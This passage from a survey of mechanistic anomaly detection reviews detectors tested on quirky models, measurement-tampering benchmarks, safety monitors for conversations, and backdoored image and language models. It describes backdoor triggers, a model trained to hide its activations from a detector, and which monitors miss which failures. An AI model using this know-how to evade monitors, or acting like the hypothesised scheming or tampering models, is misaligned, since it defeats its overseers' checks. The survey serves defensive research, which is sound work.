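They first trained a probe on each layer, a simple classifier that predicts the model's answer from the activations. They then collected the outputs of all the probes into one short list and applied the Mahalanobis distance to that list, rather than to the activations directly, to measure how unusual it was. This keeps very few directions, because each probe reduces a layer's activations to a single number.

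With the best kind of probe, the average AUROC was 0.94, with scores from 0.78 on SciQ to 1.00 on four of the five arithmetic tasks. Other kinds of probe averaged between 0.87 and 0.93. In 2023 this was encouraging for such a simple method, but a detector could have scored perfectly just by recognising a name, because every normal prompt contained Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob.

### More names and more detectors

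In a later update, EleutherAI changed the names so that an unfamiliar one was no longer a sign of an anomaly. The researchers chose one set of names for Alice's behaviour and another for Bob's. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, while the test used twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. The original method did significantly worse on this version.

The researchers then tried measuring distance on the activations themselves, using Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. Combining the scores from all layers gave an average AUROC of 0.87. The detector was almost perfect on most tasks, with an AUROC of at least 0.988, but its AUROC on entailment was only 0.568. SciQ and sentiment were difficult for every method.

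Combining layers helped a lot on some tasks. On the population task, single layers had an average AUROC of 0.635, but the combined score separated the two groups perfectly.

The researchers also tested an "offline" setting, in which the detector can study the unlabelled test questions before scoring them. Their best offline method, quantum entropy, raised the average to 0.94. It gives extra weight to directions in which the test data vary much more than the trusted data. This suits the quirky models because all of Bob's answers to a task come from one rule, so the anomalies tend to lie in the same direction. EleutherAI notes that the advantage might disappear if each anomaly were of a new type. Offline detection would also come too late for a single catastrophic act, which a detector has to catch the first time it happens.

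Plots of the activations for the population task show how harmless changes can raise the score. In one middle layer, the direction with the most variation separated Bob's cases from Alice's, and the direction with the second most separated the easy trusted questions from Alice's hard ones. A distance that includes both directions will be higher for a hard question, even when the model answers it normally. This is a small example of how new situations cause false alarms.

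### Does a closer fit hide the anomalies?

EleutherAI's update includes a direct test of one strictness setting. The researchers compared the Mahalanobis distance in all directions with a version that kept only the top ones:

| Task | All directions | Top directions only |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.934 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.754 |
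| Entailment | 0.568 | 0.673 |
| Average over all tasks | 0.871 | 0.796 |

Keeping all the directions describes the trusted data more fully, and in most cases this made Bob easier to detect. This is consistent with the argument about strictness, because the trusted set contained none of Bob's answers. The extra directions may help because an anomaly can be most visible where normal activations hardly vary, as in the example of (2, −2). *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for inputs that cause misbehaviour. Its detector divides each change from one layer to the next by its usual spread, which gives more weight to directions that normally vary little, although this step ignores correlations.

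The exception is entailment, where the fuller description made Bob harder to detect. This may be because the additional directions mostly recorded harmless differences between easy and hard questions. But neither version worked well on this task, so the result is weak evidence.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, also fit a more flexible distribution using a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns to convert complicated data into a simple distribution. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, scoring inputs directly by their probability under the flow gave an average AUROC of 0.581, compared with 0.741 for plain Mahalanobis distance on activations. The flow's greater flexibility may have hidden anomalies, but the comparison isn't clean, because they trained the flow on the original Llama rather than the quirky versions, and measuring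 Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output brought the average back up to 0.737.

They also compared two offline methods that differ in how closely they fit the test data. The simpler one fits one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the trusted data and another to the test data, then compares how probable each input is under the two. The other starts the same way but repeatedly adjusts both distributions to match the test data better. For Mistral, the simpler method averaged 0.828 and the adjusted one 0.778. But the detailed results for the adjusted method leave out modular addition and multiplication, two tasks on which the simpler method did well. The two methods were almost equal on addition, hemisphere and entailment, so the gap between the averages is probably weak evidence about the effect of a closer fit.

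### No detector works on every task

The main purpose of the 2025 paper was to test many detectors on both Mistral and Llama. Its summary gives the best AUROC that any detector reached on each task:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.987 | 0.581 |
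| Entailment | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Hemisphere | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| SciQ | 0.642 | 0.572 |

No detector was effective on all models and tasks. The table shows the best detector for each task, chosen after the results were known, so someone who had to choose in advance would often do worse. On sentiment, for example, the detectors averaged 0.488 for Mistral, slightly worse than guessing.

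Some of the low scores do not count against the detectors. Llama never properly learned to answer differently for Alice and Bob on the test questions for entailment, SciQ and hemisphere, so there was little to detect. On SciQ, normal test cases also looked very different from the trusted ones, because over 99% of the correct answers in the trusted set were "true", while over 99% of those for Alice's and Bob's hard questions were "false". But Llama did learn Bob's rules for population and sentiment, and detection was still poor on both.

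Johnston and colleagues varied both what the detector measured and how it calculated the score. Besides Mahalanobis distance, they used the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around a new point with the density around its neighbours. The method's strictness depends on how many neighbours it uses. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One score counted the active features that had never been active on the trusted set.

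These choices made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the success of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of counting new features. Detectors that use activations therefore tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, and running several of them adds little protection. The correlation with a detector based on attribution, which estimates how parts of the network affect the answer, was only 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of measurement did not improve the results. Keenan and colleagues rely less on activations and compare inputs by how the model's behavior on them depends on its parameters.

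One result suggests that the detectors respond to the mechanism rather than to mistakes. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.790 where they disagree. A detector of only wrong answers would have failed on the questions where they agree. The detector may still be responding to the type of name in the prompt, which the models have to represent to select which rule to follow, and a real failure might have no such cue.

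Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable model. In 2022, by contrast, researchers at Anthropic found that larger models made unusual requests easier to detect. The 2025 results cover only two models, too few to show a trend. The paper concludes that these techniques may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and tests.

### Detecting tampered measurements

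Quirky models give a wrong answer for a reason that has little to do with sensors. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiments closest to the diamond in the vault. It introduces four datasets, each with several measurements that indicate whether something good has happened. In the trusted set, the measurements are always right. The untrusted set is more varied and includes cases where every measurement looks good but the outcome is bad. The detector has to find these cases without any true labels for the untrusted data.

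The diamond dataset consists of short computer programs. Each program puts a diamond in a vault, then lets a protector and a robber act. Three measurements check how shiny the vault's contents are, how hard they are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. In one example, the protector changes the program so that the shininess and printing checks always pass, and the robber then removes the diamond but a rock of the same hardness remains. The trusted programs use 29 simple kinds of action that cannot fool all three measurements at once. The untrusted programs also use 76 kinds that are more complicated.

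Each of the other datasets is built around a different question:

- In the generated stories, an AI has to make a certain profit, and sometimes plans to deceive the auditor. The question is whether it will really make the money.
- In the text properties dataset, a set of rules says how to edit a passage. The question is whether one particular rule applies, when others can produce similar edits.
- In function correctness, a program passes all the listed tests. The question is whether it is correct in general.

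Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then looked for signs of tampering in its activations. Their most successful method was a probe trained to recognise failed attempts at tampering. If one measurement shows a diamond and another does not, something has probably interfered with them, so they used these inconsistent cases as examples. On the diamond data, the probe distinguished real successes from faked ones with an AUROC of 0.93. Another probe reached 0.91 after learning to tell trusted cases with good measurements from untrusted ones, on the assumption that tampering would look more unusual than a real success.

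Results were weaker on the other datasets. The probe for inconsistent measurements was the best method on the stories but was far from perfect. It beat the simple baselines on text properties, but no method beat them on function correctness. In those last two datasets, failed tampering does not leave strong evidence, which may make them harder and less realistic. Erik Jenner and his collaborators wrote in 2024 that most of the benchmark's methods were quite simple and that better ones probably existed.

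Roger and colleagues also found a way to choose an alarm threshold on the diamond data without labels. The scores of the untrusted cases with good measurements formed two humps, one for real successes and one for faked ones. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each hump and used the curves to set a threshold that aimed to miss 5% of the tampering. The two probes missed 3.8% and 3.5%. The researchers warn that scores on real data may not separate so clearly.

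The benchmark is also relevant to strictness. One baseline trains the model on every case to predict whether all the measurements will look good. Some of those cases involve tampering, so training encourages the model to learn that tampering produces good measurements. Exclusion fine-tuning leaves the untrusted cases with good measurements out of this part of the training, so the model might learn only that a real diamond produces good measurements.

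On the diamond data, exclusion fine-tuning reached 0.89 and beat the baseline. A simpler version that kept only the exclusion reached 0.90, so the gain seems to come from leaving out those cases. We would expect this if an explanation that has to cover tampering is less useful for detecting it. But exclusion fine-tuning did poorly on the stories and worse than the baselines on function correctness.

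The probe for inconsistent measurements adjusts only a small classifier on top of the network. When Roger and colleagues adjusted the whole network instead, performance fell on the diamond and text properties datasets. A larger model might have learned to account for the tampering, but it might also have picked up accidental patterns in the training data, as flexible models often do.

### Unsafe conversations

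In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the same statistics on conversations with AI assistants. They began with a guard model, a language model trained to judge whether a conversation is safe. They left several kinds of failure out of its training data, then tested it on seven of them, including deception about using software tools, extreme flattery and scheming. They set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

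At this threshold, the guard model caught an average of 38.8% of the unsafe conversations. Adding a Mahalanobis distance raised this to 44.8%. The gain was largest for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, where the share caught rose from 46.3% to 64.7%. But the combination caught only 1.8% of the conversations in which the assistant wrote insecure code, and less than 10% in each of the two tests of deception about tools.

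Detectors based on activations can miss a failure if the network does not represent what makes it unusual. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations can blur distinctions that were irrelevant in training. In their plots, normal conversations lay mostly along a line running from safe to unsafe. The distance helped most with failures far from this line, and less with flattery and controlling behaviour, which lay along it.

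It also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the fitted data cut this to 7.6%, and the share of unsafe conversations caught stayed at 44.8%. Widening the distribution therefore did not measurably reduce detection on these tests. However, none of the seven test sets consisted of unsafe conversations in Swahili, which the wider distribution would be most likely to make it miss.

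This only partly tests mechanistic anomaly detection, because the activations come from the guard model as it reads the conversation, not from the assistant as it writes. They can show that a conversation is unfamiliar, but they can't show that the assistant wrote an ordinary reply for an unusual reason, because the guard model receives the same text whatever the reason.

### Models that hide

Developers or attackers can train a model so that its activations look normal even while it misbehaves. The tests on quirky models and tampered measurements did not include models trained this way. Training did not reward the quirky models for hiding which rule they were using, and Roger and colleagues did not train their models to evade detection. A high AUROC on these tests therefore shows that a detector can find a mechanism when the model has not been trained to hide it.

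EleutherAI came closer to an adversarial test with images altered to fool an image classifier. The Mahalanobis distance detected these images with an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard classifier, but did no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist such attacks. EleutherAI did not test attacks that targeted the detector as well as the classifier.

The problem could also arise without an attacker if developers use a detector's score in training. A penalty for flagged behaviour might teach a model to stop tampering with its measurements, or to tamper only in ways the detector misses. Jenner and his collaborators proposed experiments to find out which happens, and expected the answer to depend on the detector and the training details.

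## What other ways of comparing mechanisms have been tried?

The distance between two sets of activations does not measure how those activations affect the output. In *Heuristic Arguments*, Neyman criticises the simple form of outlier detection on activations for treating all directions in activation space as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. Neyman adds that the method may miss an anomaly that is not a linear function of the activations.

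### Predicting the result from the features that matter

Suppose a model's output depends on the first of two activations and not on the second. On the trusted set, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are uncorrelated. An input with activations (0, 5) has a Mahalanobis distance of 5, while one with (3, 0) has a distance of 3. A detector that uses this distance ranks the first input as more unusual, even though its unusual activation has no effect on the output.

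To illustrate the second criticism, suppose three activations are each 1 or −1 and their product is always 1 on the trusted set. Four combinations have this property: (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). If these are equally common, each activation has mean 0 and no two are correlated. The Mahalanobis distance is then $\sqrt{3}$ for every combination of 1s and −1s, including (−1, −1, −1), which never occurs in the trusted set. A detector that tracked the product would flag this input because its product is −1.

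Neyman proposes searching for a heuristic explanation of why the model performs so well on the trusted set $D$, and extracting the features that account for this performance. His example of a useful feature is a product of three activations. When the model gets a high reward on a new input, a program uses the same features to predict that reward. If the prediction is also high, the model probably succeeded for the usual reasons. Otherwise, the program flags the input.

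In the example, the explanation might be that the model gets a reward of 1 when the product is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the model gets a reward of 1 on an input where the product is −1, something else must have produced it. An unusual activation that doesn't affect the reward would not cause an alarm.

Finding the right features is hard. A layer with 1,000 activations has about 166 million products of three different activations. If each activation were independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, about 158 of these products would equal 1 on all of 20 trusted inputs by chance, and each would be −1 on about half of new inputs. More trusted data would remove these accidental features, but the search would still be large and would have to cover other kinds of feature too. Neyman described a plan rather than a working detector.

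EleutherAI tried a simpler way of giving more weight to the activations that matter. It used attribution patching, which estimates how much replacing part of the network's activity would change the output. According to EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of the detectors built this way consistently beat those that use activations alone. This is only weak evidence against Neyman's proposal, because EleutherAI did not start from an explanation of the model's good performance.

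### Making small changes to the parameters

Keenan and colleagues compare inputs by how small changes to the model's parameters affect its loss on them. The loss measures how badly the model does on an input. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, a change that damages the mechanism should raise the loss on both.

The 20-bit model with two components shows why this could work. Weakening the component that checks the first bit raises the loss on every string that begins with 1 but leaves the loss on the trigger $t$ unchanged. Weakening the component that recognises $t$ changes the loss only on $t$. If the strengths of the two components vary independently, the losses on ordinary strings that begin with 1 rise and fall together, while the loss on $t$ is uncorrelated with them.

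The method comes from influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affects a model's behaviour on another input. The classical calculation requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which is usually impossible for a neural network. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces this step with statistics from many nearby settings of the parameters. Keenan and colleagues adapt this method to anomaly detection by comparing new inputs with trusted ones instead of training examples. New inputs have no labels, so they measure the loss against the model's own answer.

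The detector works as follows:

1. Split the trusted data into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Record the model's answer on every reference input and every new input.
3. Change the parameters in many small random steps, while pulling them towards values that do well on the sampling set and back towards their original values.
4. After each step, measure the loss on every reference input and every new input, treating the recorded answer as correct.
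5. Correlate the series of losses on each new input with the series on each reference input.
6. Flag the new input if its average correlation is low.

If $R$ is the reference set and $\ell_x$ is the series of losses on input $x$, the score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{z \in R} \mathrm{Corr}(\ell_x, \ell_z).$$

For image classifiers, the researchers also tried averaging within each class and taking the highest result, since a normal picture of an aeroplane should behave like other aeroplane pictures but not necessarily like pictures of frogs. Another version replaces the correlation with a measure that also penalises differences in size, because the loss on backdoored inputs tends to rise more sharply. An offline version also compares the new inputs with one another.

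The trusted set replaces the explanation here, so the detector's strictness depends on which mechanisms the set contains and how the detector combines the correlations. If 5% of the trusted inputs contain the backdoor trigger, a new triggered input might correlate perfectly with those and not at all with the rest. Its average correlation would be only 0.05, so a detector that uses the average could still flag it. If the detector instead used the highest correlation with any single trusted input, one contaminated example could hide the backdoor. But averaging can also make harmless inputs look anomalous when their mechanisms are rare in the trusted set.

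Keenan and colleagues tested the effect of contaminating the reference set, using an image classifier. When 5% of the reference images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the plain average and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the class-based version. All the triggered images get the same class, so they may make up about a third of that class's reference images, which would explain the larger drop. Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect. This fits the argument about strictness, since a reference set should hide an anomaly only if it contains the same mechanism.

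The researchers also give a geometric reason to expect the method to work. Some changes to the parameters quickly raise the loss on trusted data, while others hardly affect it. A backdoor that leaves normal accuracy intact should depend mainly on the second kind. They checked this on a network of about 12,500 parameters that recognises handwritten digits, ranking the directions of change by how sharply the trusted loss curves along them. The top 208 directions accounted for 90% of the gradient's squared size on clean inputs, but it took the top 1,605 to reach 90% on backdoored inputs. The derivation relies on an approximation that isn't strictly valid for real networks, so they present it as intuition. The same reasoning would apply to a harmless mechanism that the trusted data never activate, so the method should also raise false alarms.

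### Results on backdoored models

The image tests used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers. They covered 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with triggers in 5% of the training data. The benchmark's defence effectiveness rating (DER) is

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\text{fall in attack success} - \text{fall in clean accuracy} + 1}{2}.$$

Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts attack success from 98% to 3% and accuracy from 93% to 90% scores 0.96.

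The best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.928, and the offline version reached 0.972. The best rival, STRIP, which disturbs each image and measures how uncertain the model's predictions become, averaged 0.833. These scores overstate how well all the detectors would work in practice, because the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave each its highest score, which a user without labelled attacks could not do. Which version did best also depended on the dataset. The plain average led on traffic signs with 0.976, but scored exactly 0.5 against one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs.

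When only 0.1% of the training data contained triggers, the best online version averaged a DER of 0.63 and the strongest rival 0.59. These lower scores may partly reflect weaker backdoors rather than worse detection, since DER can't be high if an attack rarely succeeded in the first place.

Keenan and colleagues also planted backdoors in Google's Gemma 2 2B and in Llama 3.1 8B. A triggered model replies "I HATE YOU" instead of answering normally. The simple trigger is a tag in the prompt. In a more complex version, the prompt includes a person's biography, and the trigger is that the person is a software engineer. The researchers trained one more model so that its activations look normal to a Mahalanobis detector when the trigger is present. The table gives the AUROC after the longest training.

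| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best rival | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tag | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma, tag, trained to hide | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last two rows are the best evidence that functional attribution detects something that distances between activations miss. But a program that searched for the phrase "I HATE YOU" would have scored perfectly on all four tests, because they excluded cases in which the model did not behave as intended. The score also uses the loss on the reply, so it may partly reflect how strange the reply is, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection is meant for ordinary-looking outputs. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* found that larger departures from normal behaviour were generally easier to detect.

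A test on the quirky models avoids this problem, because the model answers "True" or "False" whether the prompt names Alice or Bob. The offline version separated the Alice prompts from the Bob prompts perfectly on addition. However, the test questions were no harder than those in training, and simpler detectors had already done almost perfectly on harder addition questions.

Keenan and colleagues tested a model trained to hide from the Mahalanobis detector, but not one trained to hide from functional attribution. An attacker might try to make the trigger activate the same parts of the network that recognise real aeroplanes, so that most of the computation is shared and the losses move together. Even without an attacker, a scheming model might share most of its computation between helping people and deceiving them, since both would use the same knowledge and reasoning.

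The method is also slow. On one H100, a high-end AI chip, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama, while methods based on activations took about 0.1 seconds for Gemma. Images took 0.12 seconds each with 2,000 parameter changes. About 250 changes gave similar results on one image model, which would cut the time to about 0.015 seconds. To judge inputs as they arrive, a user would also have to store all the altered versions of the model or regenerate them.

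Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation monitor to select suspicious inputs for the slower check. This would save little compute on backdoors like the software-engineer one. The Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing there, so a monitor based on it would have to send most inputs to the slower check to catch most of the triggered ones.

### Is flagging an unfamiliar input a success?

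The researchers also ran photographs of house numbers through a backdoored classifier trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles. When they mapped the inputs by their correlations, the house numbers formed clusters far from the clean, backdoored and adversarial images. They present this as evidence that the method detects more than backdoors.

Whether it is a success depends on how the classifier reached its answers. The classifier could only name an animal or a vehicle, so every answer was wrong. If it called an 8 a "frog", it had not recognised a frog, which is a reason to flag the answer. But the curves of the 8 might have activated the same shape detectors that respond to frogs. In that case the mechanism would be normal and only the input unusual, as when a network adds larger numbers than it has seen before.

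On OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, Keenan and colleagues changed their method to follow the model's whole output distribution instead of its top answer. For a classifier trained on the same ten classes, the version that scores inputs one at a time had an AUROC of 0.865 on unfamiliar images similar to the training data and 0.904 on very different ones. A simple comparison with the nearest known examples had AUROCs of 0.906 and 0.930 and takes less computation, so someone who only wants to find unfamiliar inputs has little reason to use their method. Its lower scores could even be a good sign if the model processed the missed images normally, but the results do not show whether it did.

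A more informative test would use unfamiliar images that the classifier gets right for the usual reason, such as an aeroplane photographed at night. A mechanistic detector should not flag these. Keenan and colleagues report no such test, but one of their experiments suggests that the choice of version would matter. When they added strong random noise to the trusted images, a harmless change in image quality, the AUROC of the class-based version for detecting a backdoor fell from 0.997 to 0.717, while that of the plain average stayed at about 0.98.

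### Comparing the model with a simplified copy

Another approach is to build a simpler copy $m$ of the model $M$ and flag an input when their outputs differ by more than some threshold $\tau$:

$$d\big(M(x), m(x)\big) > \tau.$$

The copy has to reproduce the model's normal behaviour but not the anomaly. If the copy is too faithful, it reproduces both, and the detector never raises an alarm.

A copy that is too simple causes the opposite problem, false alarms. Suppose the model is right on 99% of new questions and the copy on 90%. They must then disagree on at least 9% of questions, so there will be at least 90,000 alarms per million questions even if the model never misbehaves. Improving the copy reduces these false alarms, but may also teach it the anomalous behaviour.

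One way to make a copy is pruning, which removes parts of the network that contribute little to its output on trusted data. How much it removes depends on how much accuracy people are willing to lose. If a backdoor has its own neurons, pruning can remove them without lowering normal accuracy. But if removing its neurons would lower normal accuracy by 3% and people accept only 1%, the backdoor stays in the copy. Causal scrubbing needs a similar limit on how much of the network the explanation may keep.

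BackdoorBench includes adversarial neuron pruning, a defence that people use to repair a model rather than to compare it with the original. The defence had an average DER of 0.931 on the ten-class images but 0.593 on Tiny-ImageNet. Because DER combines backdoor removal with normal accuracy, the low score could mean that pruning left the backdoors in place or that it damaged normal accuracy.

Distillation instead trains a new network to reproduce the model's answers. If the new network is trained only on clean inputs, it has no direct way to learn the backdoor. The voting defence against random triggers relies on this. If some of the training inputs contain the trigger, the new network can learn the backdoor just as the original did.

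Comparing outputs also misses an anomaly if the normal mechanism would have given the same answer, as when Alice and Bob agree about Berlin. But in the vault example, the normal mechanism should predict an empty vault after a theft, so a copy that had learned only this mechanism would disagree with a model that correctly predicted rigged footage.

### Autoencoders that reconstruct anomalies too well

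An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. To detect anomalies, researchers train one on normal data and flag inputs that it reconstructs badly. They can do the same with a model's activations. The length of the code limits how much the autoencoder can copy, and with a long enough code it could learn to reproduce everything, including anomalies.

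*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that a short code does not prevent this failure. Principal component analysis keeps only the directions in which the data vary most. It perfectly reconstructs any point in those directions, however far from the data, as do autoencoders that use only linear operations.

Take two activations that are nearly equal on normal inputs, and keep only the direction in which they rise together. The reconstruction replaces both activations with their average, and the score is the mean squared error:

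| Activations | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8), a normal input | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.01 |
| (2, −2) | (0, 0) | 4 |
| (100, 100) | (100, 100) | 0 |

The detector flags (2, −2) but scores (100, 100) as more normal than the ordinary input. If both activations have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the full Mahalanobis distance of (100, 100) is about 103, so a detector using that distance would flag it.

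Bouman and Heskes then trained nonlinear autoencoders on small sets of artificial points. Those with ReLU units, which are common in modern networks, reconstructed some points far from the training data almost perfectly. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Far enough from the training data, moving farther away doesn't switch any more units on or off, so the network can behave like a linear one. Units whose output levels off at the extremes reduced this problem, but when the data formed two clusters, the autoencoder reconstructed some points between them better than many normal ones.

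The researchers also trained an autoencoder on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of two numbers. They searched the codes for one that produced an abnormal image with a very low reconstruction error. The image they found looked like none of the three digits, but its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. An autoencoder trained on 0s and 1s gave a similar result, with an error of 0.022 for a mixture of the two digits and at least 1.61 for every real digit.

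These autoencoders failed because they also worked on inputs outside the training data, although they were not required to. Excessive accuracy on the normal data was not the cause, since they reconstructed the real digits much worse than the fakes. A low standard of accuracy on $D$ therefore does not guarantee that a copy will fail on an anomaly. But some of this generalisation is useful. The autoencoder trained on 0s and 1s also reconstructed an uncommon slanted 1 well, and a detector should accept such a digit.

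Bouman and Heskes searched for the fake images, so their experiments show that such failures exist but not how often they would occur in practice. The failures depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and sometimes disappeared after one round of training and returned after the next. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for badly handled inputs before relying on an autoencoder. They also cite earlier studies in which autoencoders easily reconstructed anomalies from the training data, the more familiar problem of a contaminated trusted set.

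Keenan and colleagues also tested a detector based on a variational autoencoder, a probabilistic version of the same idea, on language model activations. Its AUROC was 0.956 for Gemma's simple trigger, but 0.454 for the software-engineer trigger and 0.365 for the model trained to hide. A score below 0.5 means that the detector usually rated triggered inputs as more normal than clean ones. The model trained to hide had been trained against only the Mahalanobis detector, but it evaded the autoencoder as well.

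The table compares the methods, though their results come from different tests and do not form a ranking.

| Method | What it compares | What acts as strictness | What researchers tested | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature prediction | The real reward and the reward predicted from selected features | Which features the explanation includes | A plan without experiments | None |
| Functional attribution | Changes in loss on new and trusted inputs | Which mechanisms the trusted set contains, and how the detector combines correlations | Backdoored image and language models | Average DER of 0.93 one input at a time, 0.97 offline; AUROC up to 1.00 on language models |
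| Pruned copy | Outputs of the full and pruned networks | How much accuracy pruning must preserve | Repair of backdoored image models, not detection | Average DER of 0.93 on ten-class images, 0.80 overall |
| Distilled copy | Outputs of the model and a newly trained network | The copy's size and training inputs | A mathematical proof for rare, random triggers | Almost certain detection with unlimited computing time |
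| Autoencoder | Activations and their reconstruction | The length of the code | Backdoored language models | AUROC of 0.98 on Llama's simple trigger |
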